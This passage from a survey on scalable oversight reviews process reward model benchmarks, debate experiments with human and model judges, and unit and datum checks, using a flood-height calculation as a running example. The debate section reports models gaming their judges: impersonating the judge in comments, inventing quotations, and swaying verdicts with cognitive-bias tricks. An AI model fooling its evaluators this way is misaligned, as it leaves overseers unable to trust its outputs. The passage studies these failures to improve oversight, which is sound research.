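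The table shows the share of wrong steps that two checkers caught in each of the other eight categories. It also shows the share of correct steps in the same solutions that they wrongly flagged, calculated from the published accuracy on correct steps. GPT-4o acted as a critic, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest overall score of the PRMs.

| Inserted error | GPT-4o: caught | GPT-4o: false alarms | Qwen PRM: caught | Qwen PRM: false alarms |
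|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from another domain | 80.4% | 18.7% | 58.7% | 9.9% |
| Contradiction between steps | 74.3% | 15.7% | 54.5% | 8.4% |
| Redundant step | 70.4% | 33.5% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Circular reasoning | 66.2% | 34.6% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| Confident false statement | 56.5% | 9.6% | 64.1% | 5.7% |
| Statement contrary to fact | 55.4% | 11.2% | 50.6% | 6.8% |
| Subtly altered statement | 39.3% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 6.1% |
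| Missing condition | 34.7% | 11.2% | 24.1% | 6.2% |

Both checkers did fairly well on contradictions and on rules from another domain. The published examples suggest that these errors are easier to detect than a definition mismatch, though they sound similar. In the contradiction example, an early step establishes that *x*² = *x* + 1, and a later one uses *x*² = *x* − 1. These can't both be true, so a checker that compares them will find the problem. The two heights in the flood chain are both true, so comparing them reveals no contradiction.

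The domain category, defined as a statement that is valid in other domains or cases but not in the current argument, is the closest in wording to the error studied here. But in the published example, the solution equates *x*³ with the cube root of *x*, which Song and colleagues describe as valid for "root-based equations". This is false for almost every number (the cube of 8 is 512 and its cube root is 2), so a checker can reject it without considering which domain it came from.

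Missing conditions were much harder, and they resemble the dropped label in the flood chain. One problem asks for all values of *x* that satisfy (√(*x* − 3))² = 5. The altered solution rewrites the equation as |*x* − 3| = 5 and gets both 8 and −2. Only 8 is correct, because the square root requires *x* to be at least 3, a condition the rewritten equation drops.

The Qwen PRM caught about a quarter of the wrong steps in this category. GPT-4o caught 34.7%, compared with 80.4% in the domain category. Leniency explains only a small part of GPT-4o's drop, because its false alarm rate on correct steps fell much less, from 18.7% to 11.2%. On a combined measure of how well a checker treats right and wrong steps, human volunteers scored 81.6 for missing conditions, GPT-4o 62.5 and the Qwen PRM 60.3, although the human figure comes from only 50 cases.

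These low scores are a warning, but they don't measure detection rates for definition mismatches. A checker can test −2 in the original equation of the square-root problem, but it may have nothing to test the heights in the flood chain against.

The closest example is in the category of subtly altered statements. According to the mean value theorem, a smoothly changing quantity has, at some moment, a rate of change equal to its average rate over the period. For three quantities, these moments are generally different. The altered solution uses *r*\* for all three, treating true facts about different moments as facts about the same one, and concludes that all three rates match their averages at a single moment. But it also states this false version of the theorem outright, so a checker has a line to reject.

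One source problem requires converting currency. In 1992, a scoop of gelato cost 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and the task is to find how many dollars a million lire would be worth at that rate. The answer is $1,250. One altered solution adds a 10% fee that isn't in the problem, another miscalculates the result as $12,500, and a third repeats steps needlessly. None of these published versions mixes up lire and dollars, though such a mix-up would have tested the error directly.

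### Sound conclusions, bad combinations

*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the type of reasoning in which they occur. One type, integration, combines earlier conclusions into a new one. Its subcategory "integration unsoundness" covers cases where the earlier conclusions are all sound but the final conclusion drawn from them is wrong, as in a failed joining step.

Three PRMs did no worse in this subcategory than on the benchmark as a whole. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 44.2 (43.6 overall), RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B scored 56.3 (48.8 overall), and ReasonEval-7B scored 76.1 (61.9 overall). PRMs may therefore have no special difficulty detecting bad combinations of facts when the reasoning chain contains all the information they need.

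In this benchmark, a PRM can normally redo the last step and compare the results, because the solutions are to maths problems and the definition of the subcategory requires the earlier conclusions to be complete as well as sound. In the flood chain, by contrast, redoing the subtraction gives 0.30 m again. The benchmark's errors are also artificial, since GPT-4o inserted them into correct solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed cases that seemed unsuitable, and people who reviewed a tenth of the cases agreed with it 93.3% of the time.

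A PRM can also detect an error without identifying where it occurred. In an example from Li and colleagues, a solution to a differential equation never uses the given point to find an unknown constant. The omission occurs in the second step, but the PRM penalises only the fifth, where the missing constant affects the result. If a PRM did the same with the flood chain, it would penalise "the house stays dry" but not the subtraction.

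Linking each step to the earlier steps it relies on could make this easier. In a long report, the floor height and the forecast might be pages apart, and a link would help the checker find and compare them. But the link would be useful only if both figures still had their datum labels.

### A separate score for consistency

If PRMs miss inconsistencies because a single score has to cover every kind of fault, scoring consistency separately might help. PathFinder-PRM tests this. For each step, it first predicts whether there is a mathematical error, such as bad algebra, and whether there is a consistency error, meaning a conflict with the question, earlier steps or established conditions. In a second pass, it uses the step and these two predictions to produce a final score.

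Pala and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler versions. One scores each step directly. The other first predicts whether the step contains any error, without distinguishing the two kinds. The first column of results is from ProcessBench, and the rest are from PRMBench.

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench overall | Contradictions | Rules from another domain | Missing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
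| Direct score | 67.6 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| One error check, then score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 60.3 |
| Maths and consistency checks, then score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 61.7 |

Separating the two kinds of error improved the overall results, but the score for contradictions between steps fell slightly, from 70.0 to 68.7. The large improvement in that category, from 62.6 to 70.0, came from checking for errors before giving a score.

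The training labels may explain this, because they count a step as a success only if it is correct and useful for reaching the answer. A PRM that learns only from these labels has to treat a correct but unhelpful step the same way as a mistake. Asking about errors first separates the two. Distinguishing maths errors from inconsistencies then adds little, perhaps because the same line often contains both.

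The separate scores did help PathFinder-PRM guide another model. When it chose among eight possible next steps, the model solved an average of 48.3% of the problems across six problem sets, compared with 45.4% when the version with a single error check guided it. As with the earlier PRMs, these figures measure how often the model reached the right answer, so they don't show that the extra correct solutions were more consistent.

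A consistency score could in principle catch the error in the flood chain. Under the instructions for labelling the training data, a step should fit previous steps and earlier conditions, and subtracting heights with different datum labels does not. But the instructions also include a check of whether a step's mathematics is valid "on its own", and the subtraction meets that criterion. PathFinder-PRM's training data consisted of maths problems, so it is unknown whether the model would give such a step a low consistency score.

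### High scores for plausible wrong steps

Process reward models (PRMs) tend to approve wrong steps much more often than they reject right ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the training data. In the dataset from Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. A single mistake makes a solution count as wrong, so even wrong solutions contain many correct steps. A PRM trained on each step separately can therefore do well by approving most steps.

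On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B approved 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues call an approved wrong step a false positive, but in the terms used earlier for the flood chain, it is a miss, and a rejected correct step is a false alarm.

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same earlier steps. If *r*⁺ is the PRM's score for the right step and *r*⁻ its score for the wrong one, training reduces

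−log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

This quantity depends only on the right step's lead, and it shrinks as that lead grows. If the right step scores 0.85 and a nearly correct one 0.80, ordinary training pushes the second score towards zero, even though most of that step may be sound, whereas PRISM only widens the gap between the two scores.

Existing labels provided about 26,000 pairs. The researchers also used later steps from the same solution as wrong choices for an earlier point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is correct, but it is a bad next step before the work that leads to it. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training started with pairs that the PRM already separated clearly and moved on to closer ones.

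PRISM's use of later steps is relevant because a missing conversion is a skipped step. If the training data included a flood chain that converted the floor height from the old datum, "the water will be 0.16 m above the floor" would serve as a wrong choice at the point before the conversion. The PRM might then learn to give that conclusion a low score until the height is converted. This would require training solutions that include conversions, and the chain would have to keep its labels.

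On PRMBench, PRISM lowered the miss rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. The sum of the two rates fell from 73.6% to 59.8%, so PRISM did more than make the PRM stricter. Training on more data with the usual method lowered the miss rate only to 67.0%.

PRISM helped most with steps that repeat or skip part of an argument and hardly at all with conflicts between steps. By the last round of training, the score for circular reasoning had risen from 55.0 to 66.0 and the score for missing conditions from 57.7 to 62.4. The score for contradictions between steps rose only from 67.4 to 67.5, and the score for rules from another domain from 66.3 to 67.1.

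On ProcessBench, the gains largely disappeared. In its MATH collection of competition problems, PRISM located the first error in 72.6% of flawed solutions, up from 67.0%, but approved 82.0% of sound solutions, down from 91.1%. The combined score was slightly lower on three of the four collections. Using true statements as wrong choices may have taught the PRM to reject sound solutions that take a shortcut, although Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

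### Why misses limit selection

Agrawal and colleagues also show mathematically why misses matter when a PRM chooses among many solutions. Suppose a share *p* of the solutions are sound, and a checker accepts all of these and a share α of the faulty ones. If it picks at random from the solutions it accepts, the chance of getting a sound one approaches

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α)

as the number of solutions grows. If 40% of the solutions are sound and the checker accepts half of the faulty ones, the limit is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%. Generating more solutions can't raise it.

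The limit is worse for unlabelled flood chains. If the sound and faulty chains contain identical text and the checker accepts them all, α is 1 and the formula reduces to *p*. The chosen chain is then no more likely to be sound than one picked at random, however many chains the model writes.

A checker that never accepts a faulty solution doesn't have this limit. If it rejects many sound ones, it only needs more solutions to choose from. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing misses. But real PRMs make both kinds of error, so false alarms also lower the limit by removing sound solutions from the accepted group. If the rates measured for single steps on PRMBench applied to complete solutions, and half of those solutions were sound, PRISM would raise the limit from 58% to 65%.

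The researchers also used PRISM's scores to train a very small model with 1.5 billion parameters. It answered 42.5% of grade-school problems correctly, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original PRM. On olympiad problems, it answered 4.0% correctly, compared with 5.0%. The test counted only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the model's reasoning became more consistent. Much larger models might respond differently.

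### From mathematics to measurements

In most maths problems, a symbol keeps one meaning throughout. If *x* is the price of a pencil in the first line, it is still that price in the last. Training a PRM on solutions to such problems gives it little evidence that two numbers with the same unit may not be comparable. It may learn the opposite, since subtracting one length from another is nearly always a correct step in its training data.

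Song and colleagues extended PRMBench to physics, chemistry and biology, where quantities have units and conventions vary more. On average, PRMs did worse in these sciences than in mathematics, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did better, scoring between 71.1 and 73.7 in the three sciences and 68.2 in mathematics. For missing conditions, it scored at least 72.9 in the sciences and 60.3 in mathematics.

Science problems may not be easier for the model. About 37% of the steps in the physics cases are wrong, compared with 16% in the maths cases. The score depends partly on the share of a checker's objections that are justified, which tends to rise when there are more errors to find. The science cases also use the same kinds of inserted error as the maths cases, so a mistake with units would be counted under a general heading. The scores don't show how many such mistakes there were or how many a PRM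 caught.

The results from mathematics carry over best to chains that keep their labels. If both datums are in the text, noticing that they differ is similar to noticing a contradiction or a violated condition. The scores for those two kinds of error suggest that PRMs would catch some mismatches and miss many. For chains without labels, even a perfect score in mathematics would be weak evidence that a PRM could catch the mismatch, because the maths benchmarks include the information needed to find each error.

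A direct test would be fairly easy to build from pairs of flood chains with the same numbers. Both heights would use NAVD 88 in one chain, but only the crest would in the other. A PRM that can detect mismatched datums should score the subtraction much lower in the second chain. Removing the labels and adding the certificate and the forecast to the PRM's input would show whether it uses those documents to identify a convention that the chain omits. Similar pairs could mix feet with metres, or speeds relative to the air with distances over the ground. Adding correct conversions to some of the chains would show whether the PRM gives them credit or lowers the score whenever a chain mentions two datums.

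## Experiments on debate with human and model judges

Experiments show that an opponent can help a judge by quoting evidence that a single adviser leaves out and by checking an answer better than the judge can alone. The homeowner in the flood example would need both kinds of help, because someone has to quote the two datum labels and the judge has to understand why they matter. No debate experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to use science questions that depend on units or definitions, so the evidence comes from other kinds of questions.

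Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had models argue over whether a program or a puzzle solution was correct (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues had 507 people and several language models judge debates over claims about little-known technologies (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two models (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

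| Study | Could a debater win with true statements only? | Cross-examination? | Did judges see the source's definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Yes, by quoting selectively | No, but judges could ask questions | Only if a debater quoted them |
| Elasky and colleagues | Possibly, but they didn't measure it | No | Yes, judges had the full problem |
| Carro and colleagues | Possibly, but they didn't measure it | No | No, judges read only the debate |
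| Liu and colleagues | Yes, debaters had to keep to the story's facts | No | No, judges read only the debate |

### Evidence that a lone adviser leaves out

In the 2023 study, the judge saw a question and two possible answers, and each debater defended one of them. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotation from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

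For comparison, other judges took part in consultancy, in which they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the advisers quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters together. Advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

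A dishonest adviser on the flood could likewise quote both heights accurately but leave out the datums, and an opponent with the same documents could supply them. This is the best experimental support for using debate against definition mismatches, but debate depends on a skilled opponent. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well.

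The published percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates. Two of the 24 involved questions that depended on slight differences in meaning, which is too few to tell whether debate handles such questions badly. A short story by one author also gives debaters little opportunity to combine figures that use different conventions.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did and often repeated itself. With better model debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

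### When the judge can see the whole problem

If the judge already has all the evidence, an opponent has none to reveal and can help only by checking the answer. Experiments in 2024 found smaller and less consistent gains from debate under this condition. Elasky and colleagues studied this condition with 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver must work out a hidden rule for transforming a grid.

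One model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also examined the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself.

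| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Programs | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

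Debate helped three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the problem and the answer. With the critic's help, the judge came within three points of the critic's score. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Both problems occurred in the same pairs, so it is unclear from five pairs which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

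Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, and nearly all of it came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the flood example, it might therefore be enough for the critic to point out in one sentence that the certificate uses NGVD 29 and the forecast uses NAVD 88, provided the judge then looks at the two documents.

The critics' own mistakes are less encouraging, since most were approvals of wrong solutions rather than invented faults in correct ones. A critic that shares the homeowner's assumption about datums would probably approve the subtraction too. It is free to agree, so nothing in this format would make it look harder. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online post about the work, objected that the format was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that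 it wasn't adversarial.

One by-product of the experiments is closer to a definition mismatch. While running debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the researchers noticed that some written specifications didn't match the tests that scored the programs, so a program could be correct under one and wrong under the other. They used the debate transcripts to find such cases and built a corrected version of the benchmark. Debate can therefore reveal a conflict between two definitions of success, at least when people read the transcripts afterwards.

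### Critics that learn to quibble

These critics were not trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to write solutions to maths problems and to criticise them, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The critic's reward was the share of eight votes that went against the solution.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and the model's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher, at 74.7%, and stayed near its peak. The critic mainly pointed out steps that the solution had skipped and complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The complaints about wording occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

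In some problems, the answer depends on whether "number" includes complex numbers, which is a question of scope. But the critic had a reason to raise such questions even when they didn't matter. A critic trained this way might object to the datums in every calculation, including those that use only one datum. A judge would need the documents to dismiss these false alarms without guessing.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. The highlighted quotations in the 2023 study prevent this, which makes them valuable in disputes about definitions. The weakened judge also did better when the solver could reply to the critic, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than they were for Elasky and colleagues.

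Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words because in early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They worry that such limits prevent critics from explaining subtle errors. A critic can name two datums in a few words, but may need many more to explain why two statistics cover different people.

### The same facts, presented differently

Debaters in the detective experiment could interpret the evidence freely but couldn't invent any. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears the day before a big game. One side correctly accuses his mother, who has locked him in the basement to keep him from playing, and the other argues that he staged his own disappearance. Each side makes three speeches. In the first, it presents facts from the story that favour its case, and in the other two it argues from the evidence.

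Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by making them longer, using technical jargon, relying on the influence of information given early, or including logical fallacies. They applied each change sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent person. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half the verdicts would win about 59%.

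This supports the general concern that a debater can gain an advantage without stating a false fact. It is much weaker evidence about correct facts combined wrongly, because only the versions with fallacies tested bad reasoning directly. The fallacies had an estimated effect of 7.1 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the true effect could be zero. The seven fallacies didn't include equivocation. The closest was hasty generalisation, which applies a true observation beyond its scope.

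Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so judges never read a reply to the added fallacy. The experiment measures how easily such arguments sway people, but it doesn't test whether an opponent can expose them.

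The judges also had trouble with the task itself. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average little better than guessing. Those who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Of the 88 people who correctly identified the altered side, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of the rest. Pointing out a trick seems likely to help, but these comparisons don't prove it, because better judges may also be better at noticing tricks.

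### People and models as judges

The experiment by Carro and colleagues came closest to scientific questions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, on ten developments such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The table shows the results for people who judged alone and for models given no special instructions about what to believe.

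| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's gain from debate was statistically significant, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. But the 92 people in the debate group started below chance, with 38 correct answers, and ended with 53, which on its own isn't clearly better than guessing. A second group, who read debates before discussing them with others, improved from 52% to 63%. Pooling the two groups gives a final accuracy of about 61%, which is harder to explain by chance.

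The paper's title overstates the contrast between human and model judges. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and several other models started with so many correct answers that they had little room to improve. Facts about these technologies were probably in the models' training data. The researchers acknowledge that some judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, that the questions didn't require long chains of reasoning, and that no outside experts had checked the statements.

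They also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief about the general topic, much like assuming that all heights above sea level are comparable. Debate raised the accuracy of misled Gemini 2.5 Pro judges from 4% to 20%, but lowered that of misled Claude Sonnet 4 judges from 13% to 8%. The instructions told judges both to adopt the belief and to revise it for good reasons, so judges may sometimes have kept the belief because they were following instructions.

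Adding judges didn't solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). If copies of the same model all misread a definition in the same way, a larger panel of them will probably confirm the mistake.

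Each debater had to argue consistently with a general position, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. This rule limits what the study can show about definitions. Carro and colleagues introduced it to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language, because they expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards the same position in different words. One false statement was that US policy in the 1970s had concentrated on exploratory research, when it had restricted an existing market. A debater might have made that more defensible by using "market" to mean only American-built aircraft, none of which ever entered service. The rule made the debates clearer by excluding such arguments, which would have tested judges on a change of scope.

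### Obfuscated arguments after 2023

Michael and colleagues reported that obfuscated arguments, a problem in OpenAI's informal trials in 2019, were not a significant problem in their setting. They pointed out that the earlier trials had used questions chosen to be tricky and had no quotations to settle disputes. Their own debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, so debaters had little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps. They recommended watching for the problem on harder questions.

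Later work hasn't settled how common the problem is. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still considered it serious enough to design prover-estimator debate around it, while Elasky and colleagues argued that it doesn't directly apply to their short exchanges. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model to play prover and estimator on the same collection of reading questions as the 2023 study. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

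Guan and Hou argue that model size alone doesn't explain the failure, and that ordinary training doesn't move models towards honesty, even with rewards that favour it in theory. But their models had only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Larger models might do better. None of these experiments used a calculation with hundreds of measurements, where one height in the wrong datum would be hardest to find.

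### Questions from judges and questions from opponents

Cross-examination should be easy to run with language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask whether a statement is true. No published experiment appears to have tested this with models.

Researchers have tested letting the judge ask questions. In the 2024 work with more persuasive models, one version let the judge question either debater after each round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) omitted this version because it had brought no improvement with human or model judges. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in preliminary trials. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), models "cross-examine" each other with follow-up questions, but they remember the whole exchange,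 and the purpose is to rank the models.

These results are weak evidence against cross-examination. A judge who has never heard of datums won't think to ask about them, but an opponent who has read the certificate will. The debaters who answered the judge also remembered the whole exchange, which cross-examination doesn't allow.

Sometimes the person asking a question doesn't specify a definition. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so debates over unclear questions became arguments about what the writer had meant. They suggest that in real use, debaters might need to ask the user for details before choosing an answer. They also warn that a debater could persuade the user to accept an interpretation that leads to a worse answer. For example, if the question is how much warming is left before 1.5 °C, a debater defending the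 wrong answer of 0.31 °C would have a reason to suggest a later baseline.

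## Automatic checks of units, datums and definitions

Models that check reasoning often miss a mismatch between two labels even when they are given both. A simple program can compare every pair of labels it receives and will always give the same result for the same pair. Engineers and programmers have used such checks for decades, and in 2026 several research groups applied them to the output of language models. The checks work best where conventions are already machine-readable, as in company accounts. Elsewhere, a person or a language model has to write the labels first, and the program usually can't check whether they are right.

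### What dimensional analysis catches

Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of an equation have the same physical dimensions, such as length, mass or time. Suppose a 2 kg object moves at 3 m/s. Its kinetic energy is

½ × 2 kg × (3 m/s)² = 9 kg·m²/s² = 9 joules.

Someone who forgets to square the speed when calculating kinetic energy might get 3 kg·m/s. That can't be an energy, whatever the number, because the units are missing a factor of metres per second. Checking the units catches this error without requiring the right answer, which makes the check attractive for overseeing a model on problems that nobody has solved.

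Many errors don't change the dimensions. Forgetting the ½ gives 18 joules, which is still an energy. Feet and metres are both lengths, so a check must also compare units to catch a mix-up between them. The thruster figures for the Mars Climate Orbiter had the dimensions of an impulse in either unit. A program could have caught that error by comparing units, but the file's official unit was in a separate specification.

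The flood calculation passes both kinds of check. It subtracts 3.20 m from 3.50 m and gets 0.30 m, and metres minus metres gives metres. The calculation doesn't include what each measurement's zero is, so the program can't compare the two zero points.

### Heights as points with an origin

A stronger rule separates positions on a scale from differences between them. A height above a datum, a date and a temperature in degrees Celsius are all positions, measured from an origin. A clearance of 0.30 m or an interval of four days is a difference and has no origin. Positions and differences can also convert differently between units. A temperature of 20 °C is 68 °F, but a rise of 20 °C is a rise of 36 °F.

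| Operation | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Point minus point | A difference | Both points have the same origin |
| Point plus difference | A point | It keeps the first point's origin |
| Difference plus difference | A difference | No condition on origins |
| Point plus point | Not allowed | |

Under this rule, the certificate's floor height becomes "3.50 m from the zero of NGVD 29" and the forecast's height becomes "3.20 m from the zero of NAVD 88". The origins differ, so the program rejects the subtraction until someone supplies the shift for Broward County, −0.46 m. The shift converts the floor height to 3.04 m from the zero of NAVD 88, and the program then subtracts the forecast's height to get the correct result, −0.16 m.

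A program that records base periods would likewise refuse to subtract NASA's 1.19 °C from the Paris limit of 1.5 °C.

These checks work only if someone has recorded the origin. If the builder wrote only "floor 3.50 m", a strict program rejects the height until somebody supplies a datum. Another program might assume NAVD 88 whenever the field is empty, but if the height was measured from a different datum, the program then accepts the bad subtraction. The rule also doesn't cover scope. Dividing a city's burglaries by a metropolitan area's population involves no origins, so a program would need a separate label for the area each figure covers to catch that error.

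### Units and frames in program code

Some programming languages check units before a program runs. In F#, a programmer can declare one number in metres and another in feet, and the compiler, which translates the program for the computer, reports an error if the program adds them. The computer scientist Andrew Kennedy developed much of the theory behind this feature.

If a programmer declared both flood heights in metres, the compiler would accept the subtraction even though one height is above NGVD 29 and the other is above NAVD 88. Treating each height as a point on its datum, and the height of a doorstep as a difference, lets the compiler reject that subtraction but still add a 0.2 m doorstep to the floor height. Declaring "metres above NGVD 29" and "metres above NAVD 88" as two separate units would also block the subtraction, but the compiler would then refuse to add the doorstep, because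 plain metres would be a third unit.

Robot software has a similar problem with reference frames. A camera reports positions relative to itself, while the wheels and the map each use a different frame, so the software constantly has to translate between them. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software, gives each frame a unique name. According to TU Delft's course manual *Spatial frames and TF2*, many types of message include a header field that names the frame. These messages therefore include the convention with the data, as the National Geodetic Survey's sheets do.

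Programmers can still use the data wrongly after reading it. Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021) built *PhysFrame*, a tool that infers which coordinate frame each variable in a program belongs to, without the programmer having to declare it, and reports inconsistencies. In 180 public ROS projects, it reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 (81%) were real. The researchers sent 52 of these to the developers, who by publication had sent 18 responses and fixed or acknowledged 15 problems.

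This is direct evidence that programmers mix reference frames in working code, and that a program can find such errors without running the robot. However, the 81% is the share of warnings that were correct, and doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed. Code is also easier to check than a chain of thought, because it refers to a variable by the same name each time, while a model writing prose can call the same height "the floor", "3.50 m" or "it".

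### A unit library inside a process reward model

Ordinary process reward models judge a step from its text. Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, place a calculating program before such a model. A small language model reads the problem and lists each given quantity with a name, a value and a unit. It captured everything correctly in 95.2% of cases. The solver must then write each step in a fixed format that includes an operation from a list, references to the quantities used, and the result with its unit.

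The program carries out the operation itself and discards the step if the stated result is off by more than about one part in 100,000 or if the units don't match. It checks the units with Pint, an open-source library for physical units. The remaining steps go to the PRM, which judges whether they make sense for the problem.

In the paper's example, the question asks for the kinetic energy of the 2 kg object, but a step calculates its momentum instead, 2 × 3 = 6 kg·m/s. The program accepts the step because the arithmetic and the unit are both right for a momentum. Rejecting it is the PRM's job. (A check of the final answer's dimensions against the question would catch this particular mistake too, since a momentum isn't an energy.)

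To train the PRM for that job, Zi and colleagues produced 140,000 wrong steps that all pass the program. GPT-5.2 generated either a plausible but wrong formula or a different input with the same unit, such as the final velocity in place of the initial one. The program then recalculated the result so that the arithmetic was correct. Training on only one of these two kinds scored more than four points lower than training on both.

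Steps with a swapped input resemble a definition mismatch, because the units agree and no calculation is wrong. When a step uses the final velocity by mistake, the right quantity is usually elsewhere in the problem. The flood chain is harder in this respect because it has only one floor height and needs a conversion. The format also has no field for a datum. The list of given quantities would contain a floor at 3.50 m and a crest at 3.20 m, and the datum would be recorded only if the small language model happened to include it in a name. The program would accept the subtraction, and the PRM would have to find the problem from the remaining text.

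The table compares the system with the program, the system without it, and an established PRM of the same size. The first row is from ProcessBench and the others are from PRMBench.

| Test | Without the program | With the program | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the first error, average | 68.8 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Contradictions between steps | 68.2 | 72.2 | 67.3 |
| Rules from another domain | 66.4 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
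| Missing conditions | 58.4 | 63.5 | 57.6 |

The program helped on every test, but the tests are mostly maths problems in which few quantities have units. Most of the gain probably comes from redoing the arithmetic. On harder science questions, the program raised average accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Zi and colleagues attribute this gain partly to fewer unit-conversion errors, but they only compared results with and without the whole program, so the effect of checking units alone is unknown.

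In another comparison, a model attempted 100 longer maths problems by writing ordinary Python code. In 21% of them, the code ran without an error message but its logic was wrong. With the new system, this happened in 5%. Zi and colleagues expect more trouble with real engineering questions because these rely on unstated assumptions, and an unstated datum is one such assumption.

### Rewarding units that a program can read

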